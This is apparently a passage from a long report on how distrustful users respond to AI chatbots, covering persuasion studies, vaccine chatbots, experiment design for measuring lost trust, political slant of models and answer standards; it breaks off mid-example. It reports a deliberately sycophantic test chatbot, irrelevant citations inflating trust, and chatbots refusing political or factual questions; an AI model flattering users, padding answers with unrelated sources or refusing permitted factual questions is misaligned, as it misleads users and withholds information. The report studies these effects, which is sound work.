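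The researchers' exclusions may also explain part of the difference. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which left about 180 in the human-label group. The excluded people may have been more suspicious in general. If none of them had changed their minds, including them would reduce the human label's effect from 13 points to about 9, much closer to the AI label's 7. But Boissin and colleagues repeated their analysis without the people who had detected the AI and still found no difference between the labels, so excluding suspicious people doesn't necessarily create one.

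To keep the messages comparable, Ballot and colleagues also had the AI rewrite its replies in both groups to sound human. This made the replies less polite, and some participants may have disliked getting blunt replies from something they knew was a machine.

An honest chatbot has to admit that it is an AI, so an operator cannot gain anything by presenting it as human. But people who distrusted the vaccine, and who knew or believed they were talking to an AI, still became 7 points less confident in their conspiracy theory, while the control group became slightly more confident.

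### A chatbot that presents both sides

Distrustful people may also trust a chatbot without learning much from it. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments in which Shreya Dubey and colleagues tested a chatbot called Infobot. Infobot offered eight headlines about climate change, four from the scientific mainstream and four from alternative viewpoints, some of which called climate change a hoax. Participants chose at least four to read in summary and then rated the chatbot.

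In the first experiment, with 177 people, those with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted Infobot more than those with weak ones did, and were more willing to use such a tool again. A second experiment had the same result for conspiracy beliefs about climate change, although it compared only 23 strong believers with 35 others.

Dubey suspects that conspiracy believers liked seeing their views given equal standing with mainstream science. That would fit the experiment by Güngör and colleagues, in which agreement greatly increased trust in an author. But every participant used the same chatbot, so without a second version that gave only the scientific view, we can't tell how much of the trust came from presenting both views.

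The experiments also did not measure whether anyone became better informed. In the first experiment, strong conspiracy believers opened about as many mainstream articles as other participants, but spent less time reading the mainstream summaries than the alternative ones. They may have trusted Infobot partly because it let them skim the summaries they disagreed with.

Dubey warns that this kind of balance can give fringe claims the same weight as a scientific consensus, so an AI that earns trust this way risks being less honest about the evidence. The chatbots that instead argued against conspiracy theories changed people's minds, though it's unclear how many of those people would have chosen to talk to them again.

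### Vaccine chatbots

Health agencies have tried chatbots on people reluctant to be vaccinated. These trials are closer to real deployment, and their results are less encouraging.

*Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 177 adults in Hong Kong who were unvaccinated against COVID-19 or had accepted vaccination only under pressure, such as an employer's mandate. For five weeks, one group took a weekly online lesson and discussed it with a chatbot. The chatbot used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that explores people's mixed feelings instead of arguing with them. The control group received weekly messages with links to government websites.

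The chatbot group did not become significantly less hesitant about vaccines than the control group. Readiness to take a COVID-19 vaccine and trust in the government's vaccine information did improve, but the advantage faded:

| Measure | Group | Before | After 5 weeks | 3 months later | 6 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness (0–10) | Chatbot | 2.7 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Readiness (0–10) | Control | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
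| Trust in government (0–100) | Chatbot | 40.7 | 55.6 | 47.2 | 48.6 |
| Trust in government (0–100) | Control | 42.0 | 44.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 |

The two differences between the groups were only just statistically significant right after the lessons, and neither was significant at three or six months. The trial was too small to rule out that some of the gain in trust lasted.

The initial rise still suggests that a chatbot can change how people see the institution behind its answers. But one of the five lessons was about the government's efforts during the pandemic, so the chatbot may have contributed little to the rise. The timing was also poor. Some participants said afterwards that infections had already peaked and they no longer saw any need for a vaccine, a reason to refuse that is unrelated to trust.

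*Florence Chatbot Evaluations, WHO Dialogic Commitment, and Vaccination Intention* (Lan, Zhu and Cheng, 2026) reports a survey of 416 Americans who tried a chatbot that the World Health Organization (WHO) presents as a digital health worker. Those who found the chatbot competent and caring also tended to see the WHO as more willing to listen. The survey can't establish which opinion came first. People who already liked the WHO may have rated its chatbot more favorably, and distrustful people may dislike the chatbot for the same reason they dislike the organization.

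Lan and colleagues also summarize two randomized trials with contrasting results. In one, a chatbot made people more willing to have the HPV vaccine in the short term but had no lasting advantage over ordinary public health materials. In the other, conducted in the field in Argentina, a two-way chatbot led more people to get a COVID-19 vaccination than a one-way reminder did. The Argentine trial is valuable because it measured what people did. But a chatbot can raise vaccination by answering practical questions, such as where to go, so the increase may not have come from people who distrusted vaccines.

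### Who is missing from these studies

Almost all the experiments that found learning without trust recruited people from online panels. Ballot and colleagues accepted only people who had used chatbots before, as did Lan and colleagues. In the Quinnipiac poll, 27% of Americans said they had never used AI tools. This group probably includes many of the people who distrust AI most, and experiments like these don't measure how they would respond.

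The conversations were also short, and participants had a reason to finish them. Boissin and colleagues' chatbot had two rounds to persuade participants, and Ballot and colleagues' had three. He and colleagues paid participants $4 for about 20 minutes and required at least one exchange about every headline.

Some people dropped out even though they were being paid. In Costello and colleagues' newer experiment, 5.1% of those who began a full conversation about their conspiracy theory dropped out, compared with 0.8% of those who received a single message arguing against it. In Boissin and colleagues' study, 43% dropped out with the AI label and 47% with the expert label. Both teams' results held when they assumed that everyone who left had learned nothing. In Hong Kong, where the programme lasted five weeks, participants completed 76% of the required sessions with the chatbot and 89% with the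 government links, though the chatbot also took more of their time.

Distrust could reduce learning more by keeping people from having conversations with AI than by making them resist its arguments. People with low trust in AI learned about 60% as much from a conversation as people with high trust. If they were also only half as likely to have the conversation, the average benefit across the whole low-trust group would be about 30% of that in the high-trust group. An operator who studied only completed conversations would miss the benefit lost among people who didn't complete one.

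He and colleagues' experiments also don't show whether distrustful people keep learning from a chatbot after they discover it made an error. Given the chatbots' accuracy, the average participant received about one wrong or inconclusive verdict in eight. But people often believed the wrong ones, so most of these errors probably went unnoticed and didn't reduce trust in the chatbot. Participants learned which headlines were true only at a debriefing, after they had given all their ratings. To test how discovering errors affects distrustful people, a researcher would have to ask them after the debriefing to use the same chatbot again, and count how many did.

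## Measuring the loss of trust in a deployment

An operator can run this kind of follow-up on their own chatbot. In the basic experiment, the operator shows users correct and false answers to routine questions and to questions tied to their identity, then compares how much trust users lose after each error and who comes back. Most of the work is choosing the questions and recruiting enough people.

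### Choosing the questions

An operator has to ask users which questions are identity-laden, because its own guesses will miss some. A list limited to politics, religion and health would have left out the timers and song requests that a voice assistant got wrong for Black users. The operator can take a few dozen common questions from the chatbot's logs and ask a sample of users how much each one bears on a group, belief or trait they consider part of who they are. Users should also rate how much a wrong answer could harm their health or waste their time or money. Someone with diabetes may consider a question about insulin doses extremely important but unrelated to their identity.

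The most useful questions are identity-laden for some users and routine for others, because the operator can show both groups exactly the same answer.

Participants should also say in advance how sure they are that various statements are true. It's best to ask about a week before the experiment and to mix in unrelated statements, since someone who has just told a researcher how much the priesthood means to them may be watching for an insult.

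### Setting up the comparison

The core of the experiment is four randomly assigned groups, each of which gets a different kind of answer during an otherwise ordinary conversation:

| | Correct answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-laden (for Catholics) | "Most Roman Catholic priests may not marry." | "Most Roman Catholic priests are married." |
| Routine | "Most British lighthouses have no resident keeper." | "Most British lighthouses have a resident keeper." |

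Neither falsehood would have practical consequences for most users. A pretest should confirm this with raters who judge only those consequences. It should also confirm that people are about equally sure that each statement is false, because an error that nobody notices can't reduce trust. The answer should come at the same point in every conversation, since late errors can damage trust more than early ones.

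One pair of questions isn't enough, and a dozen would be safer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. When the chatbot was wrong, people's success varied more from question to question than from person to person. An experiment with a single question about priests might therefore measure something peculiar to that question. Yazan and colleagues also matched their answers well, by generating a correct and an incorrect answer to each question with the same AI model, then trimming words and links until the two were similar in structure.

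To study true answers that users reject, the operator needs two more groups. The chatbot tells one group that married men commonly served as priests for the church's first thousand years, and tells the other an equally surprising truth about a neutral subject, such as that a day on Venus is longer than its year. Participants' beliefs, recorded beforehand, show who was likely to reject each answer. Asking participants afterwards whether the answer was true is a poor substitute, because some may call a true answer false because they have lost trust in the chatbot.

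All participants must eventually be told the truth. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had people discuss real personal conflicts with a deliberately sycophantic chatbot. Afterwards they told participants that they had assigned the chatbot's stance and that the stance wasn't an actual judgment of them.

An immediate explanation like this would spoil any later measurement of trust, because participants would know that the researchers had planted the error. Waiting a week to explain would leave some people with a false belief until then. A reasonable compromise is to give everyone a sheet of correct facts after their first ratings, and to explain after their last ratings that the researchers planted the errors. The later ratings will then measure trust among users who know about the error, including some who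 missed it at first. The operator should run the study with volunteers on a copy of the chatbot, and never plant falsehoods in the live service.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Trust in competence | Ratings of how capable, dependable, consistent and meticulous the chatbot is |
| Trust in integrity | Ratings of whether it is truthful, genuine, considerate and moral, and has integrity and goodwill |
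| Reliance | How often users change their own answer to match the chatbot's, both when it is right and when it is wrong |
| Checking | Web pages that users open, and requests for a source |
| Return | Whether users come back, unpaid, over the next week or more, and what they ask about |
| Spillover | Trust and reliance on an unrelated subject, such as train times |

The trust items come from the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, a questionnaire also used in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). It scores the two kinds of trust separately, which is necessary to test this claim. Separating honesty from goodwill as well probably isn't worthwhile, because people's ratings of the two correlated at 0.97 in *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026).

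It's more useful to ask users about their trust in the company as well as the chatbot, since they may blame either one. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) similarly measured trust in a technician, the technician's AI assistant and the two as a team separately.

Yazan and colleagues measured reliance by whether people chose the chatbot's answer, but some people would have chosen that answer without the chatbot. Asking users for their own answer first solves this problem. Biswas and Lin divide users who check answers into those who ask for evidence ("What is your source?") and those who dispute the answer or offer a correction. An operator should count these separately, because only a dispute clearly shows that the user thinks the answer is false. A careful user may ask for a source without doubting the answer.

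Trust can change after the conversation ends. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated their own conversations with AI, then rated them again about two days later. Their trust ratings changed more clearly than their other ratings. Some participants had since run the code or cooked the recipe the AI had given them. Eight people are too few to establish the size of the change, but the reasons they gave would apply to many users.

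Records of ordinary use can't replace an experiment. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) analysed chat histories donated by 36 students. After a week with more inconsistent answers, students tended to send fewer messages. But students who got more inconsistent answers overall also tended to use ChatGPT over a longer period. This second result is shaky, since the statistical model had 23 explanatory variables for 36 students. It may also arise because people who use a chatbot more run into more of its errors. Random assignment avoids this problem because heavy users are equally likely to end up in any group.

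### Why stated trust and behaviour differ

A user who rates a chatbot lower after an error won't necessarily rely on it less. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants could search the web freely while a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 on none. Checking depended mostly on the person and very little on the question or whether the chatbot was right. Someone who habitually doesn't check might rate the chatbot lower after an error and still not check its next answer.

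People who checked a larger number of ordinary websites didn't get more questions right. Yazan and colleagues suggest that even people with low trust anchored on the chatbot's answer, which they saw first, then looked for a source that agreed with it and treated one as enough. This is plausible, but the extension didn't record what people read on those pages.

Trust and behaviour were still partly related, since people who trusted chatbots more also agreed with the one in the experiment more often and checked other sources less. But the experiment compared trusting people with distrustful ones, so it can't establish how one person's behaviour changes when their trust falls.

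Ibrahim and colleagues showed some of their 2,610 participants a banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. Two versions of the warning reduced trust in the chatbot's morality by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, trust in its performance by 0.11, and people's stated likelihood of using it again by 0.11 to 0.15. Neither version detectably changed how strongly people believed they had been right in their personal conflict. But the margins of error include a drop of almost 0.2 standard deviations, so the warnings may have weakened the chatbot's influence about as much as trust.

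People may also rely on a source they distrust because the alternatives are less convenient. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because of social barriers to asking an expert. A distrustful patient who can't get a doctor's appointment might do the same. An operator who looked only at usage logs would see no loss of trust and might be surprised when the patient left as soon as an alternative appeared.

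### How many people the test needs

Part two of the claim concerns the difference between two losses of trust, which statisticians call an interaction:

extra loss = (trust after a correct identity-laden answer − trust after a false one) − (trust after a correct routine answer − trust after a false one)

Each of the four averages has its own sampling error, so the extra loss is harder to measure than either loss alone. With n people per group and a standard deviation of σ, its standard error is 2σ/√n. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect, using the usual 5% two-sided test, if the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. If d is the extra loss in standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is:

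n = (2 × 2.8 / d)² ≈ 31.4 / d²

| Extra loss (standard deviations) | People per group | Total for four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 125 | 500 |
| 0.3 | 350 | 1,400 |
| 0.2 | 780 | 3,100 |
| 0.1 | 3,100 | 12,500 |

If trust scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, 0.3 standard deviations is six points. This would be the extra loss if, for example, an identity-laden error lowered trust by 14 points and a routine one lowered it by eight.

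Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 people per group to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between two groups. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take about 1,400 people in each of four groups.

Many studies are much too small for this. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 psychology studies and found that their median chance of detecting an interaction of typical size was 18%. An experiment with 50 people per group would have about the same chance of detecting an extra loss of 0.3. It would miss the effect about four times in five, so a null result would be very weak evidence against the effect. A statistically significant result would also be misleading, because the estimate would have to be at least 0.55, nearly twice the true effect.

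The voice-assistant experiment by Wenzel and colleagues had about 27 people per group. By the same formula, it could reliably detect only interactions of about 1.1 standard deviations or larger. Its main finding may well be real, but it probably overestimates the effect's size.

Small studies can also exaggerate the gap between trust and behaviour. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people in research roles used an interface that lists the evidence for an AI's claims. The interface lowered their stated trust in the AI but did not significantly change how much they relied on it. A study this small would probably have missed a fall in reliance of a third of a standard deviation.

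A study can use fewer people if it adjusts for each person's trust before the conversation. If that rating correlates at 0.7 with trust afterwards, the adjustment roughly halves the number needed, from 350 per group to about 180. Giving each person both identity-laden and routine questions also helps, although one error may affect how they react to the next. A one-sided test would reduce the number too, but it would be a mistake here because it could not detect a larger loss of trust from routine errors, which the experiments in which incompetence did more damage suggest is possible.

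### What averages hide

An average fall of six points in trust could mean that every user lost six points. It could also mean that 15% of users lost 40 points and the rest lost none, in which case those 15% may be about to stop using the chatbot.

People's reactions to AI fabrications seem to vary. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said encountering them had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Only two participants reported using AI less.

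Chung and Yang sorted people into Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers by their average trust in the threat detector and how far their ratings departed from the running-score model. On average, participants gave failures more weight than successes, but only because the disbelievers did. Disbelievers also looked at the pictures themselves in 78% of trials, compared with 51% for the Bayesian decision makers.

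Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, had 51 people supervise simulated robots searching for survivors. They classed only a third as quick to lose trust and slow to regain it, 59% as "ambivalent", and 8% (about four people) as quick to gain trust and slow to lose it.

These types are convenient summaries rather than natural kinds of people, because the sorting method divides any data into as many groups as the researcher requests. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) used six profiles. It's also hard to tell in advance which type a user will be. Chung and Yang predicted participants' types from their personality and expectations with 70% accuracy, but 70% of the participants were Bayesian decision makers, so guessing that type for everyone would be just as accurate. Their method did correctly identify many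 disbelievers and oscillators, whom that guess would always miss.

An operator should sort people by the trust they report during a practice phase, before any error. If it sorted them afterwards, some people would be in the distrustful group because the error had made them distrustful. Stated trust can also understate an error's effect on people who were already distrustful, since someone who rates a chatbot at five out of 100 can lose at most five points. A test in a distrustful population might find a tiny loss of stated trust even if many users had stopped using the chatbot.

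### Signs of a bad test

The easiest flaw to spot in a study is comparing errors of unequal severity, such as false vaccine advice and a wrong opening time. A good report includes the pretest ratings of both errors so readers can judge whether the practical stakes were equal.

Losing track of users who leave is worse, because it can reverse the result. Suppose 100 people see each kind of error. After the routine error, everyone stays and trust averages 65. After the identity-laden error, 20 people whose trust has fallen to 10 leave, and the other 80 average 68. In a survey of those who stayed, the identity-laden error would appear less harmful (68 against 65), although the average for all 100 people who saw it is about 56. Studies of transcripts can miss these users too. Biswas and Lin could only study answers that got a reply, so their figures would not include a user who read something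 offensive and closed the window.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) handled this better. Its follow-up survey of Character.AI users, about a year after the first, reached 439 of 1,182 people. The researchers counted the 108 who had given up chatbots as zero use instead of dropping them, and adjusted statistically for the people who never replied. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) left out the 28 of its 183 participants who didn't finish. That probably did little harm, since about 12 were in the chatbot group and 16 in the comparison group, but researchers should always report dropouts by group.

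Researchers can also accidentally exclude the wrong people. Yazan and colleagues removed participants who finished very quickly and always chose the chatbot's answer, which is sensible quality control but may exclude some of the most reliant users. They also report that most people abandoned the survey after the introduction because of a browser extension. People who distrust technology companies may be especially unwilling to install tracking software, so in a distrustful population an operator may do better to measure how much people check answers in a supervised session on a borrowed computer.

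Finally, a test may be large enough overall but too small for the group that matters. If 19% of users are disbelievers, as in Chung and Yang's sample, an experiment with 1,400 people will include about 270 of them, or 67 per group. With that many disbelievers, it could reliably detect an extra loss of trust only if the loss were at least about 0.7 standard deviations. Detecting an extra loss of 0.3 standard deviations would take more than 7,000 ordinary users, or 1,400 people recruited because they distrust AI.

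## Writing answers to contested questions

An operator can also try to prevent some of the damage before any error occurs by changing how the chatbot answers questions on which its users disagree. Some are value questions, which people answer differently even when they agree on the facts, such as whether the United States should keep the death penalty. Others are factual, such as whether Catholic priests ever had wives. Wording that makes a chatbot seem fair on a value question can mislead users on a factual one.

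### How Americans rate the slant of AI answers

The best evidence on fair wording comes from questions about values. In 2025 the researchers Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 models 30 political questions on subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship. They showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers, without naming the models, and asked which way the answers leaned politically. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* reports that across 180,126 ratings, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views.

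Readers saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions, according to Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025). Republicans saw a stronger lean than Democrats did. OpenAI's models had the greatest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, which averaged close to neutral. Elon Musk's company xAI ranked second, although it advertises its Grok chatbot as unbiased. Grok ranked first in a later run with models released by late summer, as Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture*.

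For example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that the death penalty should be abolished because it gives people no second chance. It didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter murder, and readers saw the answer as left-leaning. A neutral answer from a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

The researchers also tested a simple remedy by instructing the models to take a neutral stance. The models then used more ambivalent language, such as "balance" and "complex". Readers saw less slant in these answers and considered them better, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models.

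Hall adds that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers rated as unslanted than to answers that favoured their own party. This suggests that people don't simply want a chatbot to agree with them, though readers may also be quicker to call an answer unslanted if they like it. The neutrality instruction is better evidence, because the researchers decided which answers it affected. But the participants were judging answers to questions they hadn't asked, and those who said they might use a chatbot may not come back to it.

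A more serious limit is that the researchers deliberately chose topics that facts alone cannot settle, so their results don't show that a neutral tone would help with the history of the priesthood. Hall thinks even a tone of "I'll just tell you facts" might strike people as biased on factual questions.

### Why later tests disagree

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* tested six newer models by checking whether their answers to political questions contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments. The figure was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro included arguments from both sides in 93% of its answers.

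Much of this result comes from the method. The *Post* told the models to write no more than 30 words, at the level of a ninth-grade student, which leaves little room for a second side. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an independent replication, removed these restrictions in stages. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell each time:

| Test conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
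|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80% | 43% |
| Replication without the 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Replication without any of the writing instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Same, without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

A question was classed as fringe if fewer than 30% of Democrats favoured the "left" answer or fewer than 30% of Republicans favoured the "right" one. One fringe question asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. Only Gemini offered an argument for conquest, and the *Post*'s method counted this as balance.

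An answer can also mention both sides and still favour one. On a stricter measure, the replication found at least some preference for the left in 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 30% of Claude's, even without the fringe questions. But AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic did the scoring, and Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had found that models are poor at predicting which answers people will see as slanted.

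Two tests from October 2026 gave very different pictures of OpenAI's models. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes a test in which six models wrote roughly 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues. Most models ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, except Grok, which differed especially on migration, crime and gender. GPT's texts were mostly neutral.

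In the other test, researchers told Grok and GPT to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US midterm races, without hedging. Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT picked the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used a developer interface and that the results don't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

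These results are compatible. A model may have a preference that mostly doesn't show in its essays but does when it has to choose, and the Swedish political center is well to the left of the American one. Forced choices are also an unreliable guide to ordinary answers. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), which tested eleven models with 30 variations of each prompt, found that restricting the possible answers made the models' output unpredictable and that a popular political quiz exaggerated some models' slant.

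An operator therefore has to measure its chatbot's slant itself, by testing it with the operator's own instructions on real questions from its users and having people from each side rate the answers. It has to repeat the test when the model changes. Americans saw Grok as the most left-leaning model in 2025, and a year later a newer version was recommending Republicans.

### Equal approval from both sides

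Reducing slant is a vague goal without a definition of a good answer. Stray's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, defines neutrality in a way that an operator can measure. Researchers show an answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly includes their view, among others. The best answer has the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. Stray calls this maximum equal approval and compares it to Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view.

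Under the equal-approval definition, an answer can change people's minds as long as both sides think the presentation was fair. Stray points out that a chatbot trained never to change anyone's mind would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the evidence might persuade someone.

The standard works well on the death penalty. Supporters would reject the Alibaba model's answer because it leaves out their reasons, so an answer that gives both sides' reasons would do better. The operator can apply the standard without deciding which side is right, but it has to decide which groups count as sides. Some people would keep the death penalty only for terrorism or mass murder, and Stray thinks a survey could handle only about three to five groups.

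Even the best answer may get low approval. Stray gives the example of whether the war in Gaza is a genocide and guesses that the winning answer might satisfy only 20% of each side. On subjects this divisive, people on both sides tend to see even careful, balanced reporting as biased, which researchers call the hostile media effect.

The factual question about priests causes more trouble. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an operator tests three answers on people who believe priests never had wives and on people who believe they once did:

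| Answer | Approval from those who say "never" | Approval from those who say "once did" | Level both sides reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Married men commonly served as priests for the first thousand years." | 20% | 95% | 20% |
| "Historians disagree about whether priests ever had wives." | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| "Married men commonly served as priests, though from the fourth century church leaders in the West told them to abstain from sex." | 45% | 90% | 45% |

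A chatbot that aimed for equal approval would give the second answer, which is false. Historians agree on this, so the chatbot would create false balance by inventing a controversy to please people who are wrong.

Stray's partial defence is that people only have to say that an answer includes their view fairly, not that it agrees with them. Someone who believes priests never had wives could call the third answer fair because it acknowledges that the ideal of celibacy is very old. But people who feel strongly may not separate fairness from agreement. Stray would also leave out fringe positions but include widely held ones, which can still be factually wrong.

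If the operator removes false answers before asking people to approve the rest, the problem disappears and the third answer wins. Equal approval then helps to choose between true answers.

### Accuracy first, then facts and values

Removing false answers first puts accuracy ahead of approval. This settles the main point about the priesthood but very little about the death penalty, because an answer can be entirely true and still be one-sided. For example, a chatbot could accurately describe five wrongful convictions without mentioning a single murder victim.

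Accuracy is also hard. Forum AI asked four major chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). If an operator focuses only on a balanced tone, its chatbot may give an answer that sounds fair but states the wrong voting deadline.

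Accurate answers can seem slanted. On climate change or vaccines, reporting the scientific evidence can put a chatbot closer to one American party than the other. The replication of the *Post*'s test mentions a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues of AI reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. Training these models purely for truthfulness gave them a modest lean to the left. To eliminate all perceived slant, an operator would have to make some of its chatbot's answers less accurate.

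Hall proposes that a chatbot should say so when the evidence is overwhelming, but that when the evidence is mixed or the question depends on competing values, it should explain the trade-offs and describe each side's view well enough that its supporters would recognize it. Hall gives an example of a chatbot getting this wrong. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini said that both were bad and that it was up to each person to decide.

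A chatbot following this standard would answer a question about the death penalty by stating the facts (people have been wrongly sentenced to death, and researchers disagree about deterrence) and then explaining what supporters and opponents value. If asked about priests, it would answer the historical question directly.

Deciding which facts are settled is difficult, and Hall admits that companies won't always get this right. Many questions also mix facts and values. Whether the tax system is unfair depends on who pays what, which is a matter of record, but also on people's views about what they owe each other. Even choosing which facts to mention involves a judgment about what matters. Equal approval can help here, because people on each side are good at noticing when an answer leaves out the fact they care about most.

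The three standards therefore work best when applied in order. The operator first rejects inaccurate answers, then separates the factual part of the question from the part about values, and finally asks people on each side whether the remaining answers treat their view fairly.

### What developers and the US government ask for

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. The announcement *Sharing the latest Model Spec* said models should avoid steering users with an agenda and be objective by default, but willing to explore any topic from any perspective. A later announcement from October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganized the document around five values, including honesty and human agency.

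In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. According to a passage he quotes from the new Spec, a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". This suggests that a model asked about the death penalty should give users the considerations and leave the verdict to them.

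Anthropic says it aims for even-handedness. It tests for this by giving a model similar requests from opposite political sides, such as essays for and against a policy, and checking whether the model handles them equally well. According to Hall, the company released this test for others to use, and its report on Claude Opus 4.5 covered even-handedness, willingness to present opposing views, and refusals. Refusals matter because a chatbot that writes the essay for one side but not the other is slanted, even if each reply sounds neutral.

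OpenAI has a similar test that distinguishes five kinds of bias. Hall's main objection to both tests is that the companies use their own models as judges, and the public is unlikely to trust a company that grades itself. Ceren Budak, a researcher quoted in Hindi's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), would like companies to state what values they build into their models, so that users know what they are using.

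A 2025 US executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", limits federal purchases to language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* notes that the order defines ideological bias broadly, with examples that include unconscious bias and systemic racism. Hall adds that the order doesn't explain how to measure bias.

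The order's two requirements can conflict. If someone asks whether employers discriminate by race, an accurate summary of the research might count as ideological because of its subject. The order applies only to government purchases, so a charity or a hospital can set its own standard. But a developer that sells the same model to all its customers may change it for all of them to comply with the order.

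### Citations, disclaimers, uncertainty and refusals

Citations seem to raise trust, even when they're unrelated to the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. For part of the group, the researchers picked the citations at random from other people's questions.

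Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and one citation raised trust as much as five. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones but still raised it, probably because few people checked them. Participants hovered over a citation, which revealed the web address, for only about 10% of the answers that had one. When they hovered over a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations (7.55 against 7.73, a difference that could be chance).

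An operator could easily abuse this. A citation should lead to a page that supports the claim, and one good source is enough. For distrustful users, the choice of source probably matters more than the number of sources, since Democrats and Republicans trust different institutions. A Catholic who suspects an AI of hostility to the church would find it harder to dismiss a church document than a newspaper article. Ding and colleagues didn't test this. Their participants chose their own questions, so most probably weren't reading answers they believed to be false.

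General disclaimers seem to do much less. In an experiment published in 2026, 508 German adults read a chatbot's answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half first saw a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. More than half the participants failed a question checking whether they remembered what the notice said, but leaving them out didn't change the result.

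A disclaimer might matter more on politics than on sunscreen, which isn't a divisive subject in Germany. The partisan warnings in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment did reduce trust, but they identified the side ChatGPT supposedly favoured. A user who is told only that AI can make mistakes still doesn't know which sentence to doubt.

Chatbots can state uncertainty more specifically. On value questions, where doubt about the right answer is usually honest, the neutrality instruction made answers more ambivalent and readers liked them better. There is no comparable evidence for factual questions. On those, the chatbot should express doubt only where the evidence is doubtful, and say what is unknown. For example, it could write "Researchers disagree about whether executions deter murder" instead of "this is a complex and sensitive topic", which gives the user no useful information.

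The remaining option is to decline to answer. When Brookings researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, most of them answered every question after a nudge or two. Gemini consistently refused, saying it had no political beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the previous version. The researchers didn't measure how refusals affect users' trust.

Declining makes sense when a user asks which party the chatbot supports or whom to vote for, though the chatbot can still describe the candidates' positions. Declining to answer a factual question makes much less sense. If a user asks whether priests ever had wives and the chatbot replies that it doesn't discuss religion, the user learns nothing and may reasonably wonder what the chatbot is withholding.

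### One question, answered badly and then well

Suppose the Catholic user asks whether the church should let priests marry. The question has a historical part and a part about values. A poor answer might be:

> This is a complex and sensitive topic. Some historians believe that priests once had wives, while others disagree. Most people now see compulsory celibacy as outdated, and ending it would solve the shortage of priests. AI can make mistakes, so please check important information.

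This answer manages to be timid about the history and opinionated about the values. A better one would be:

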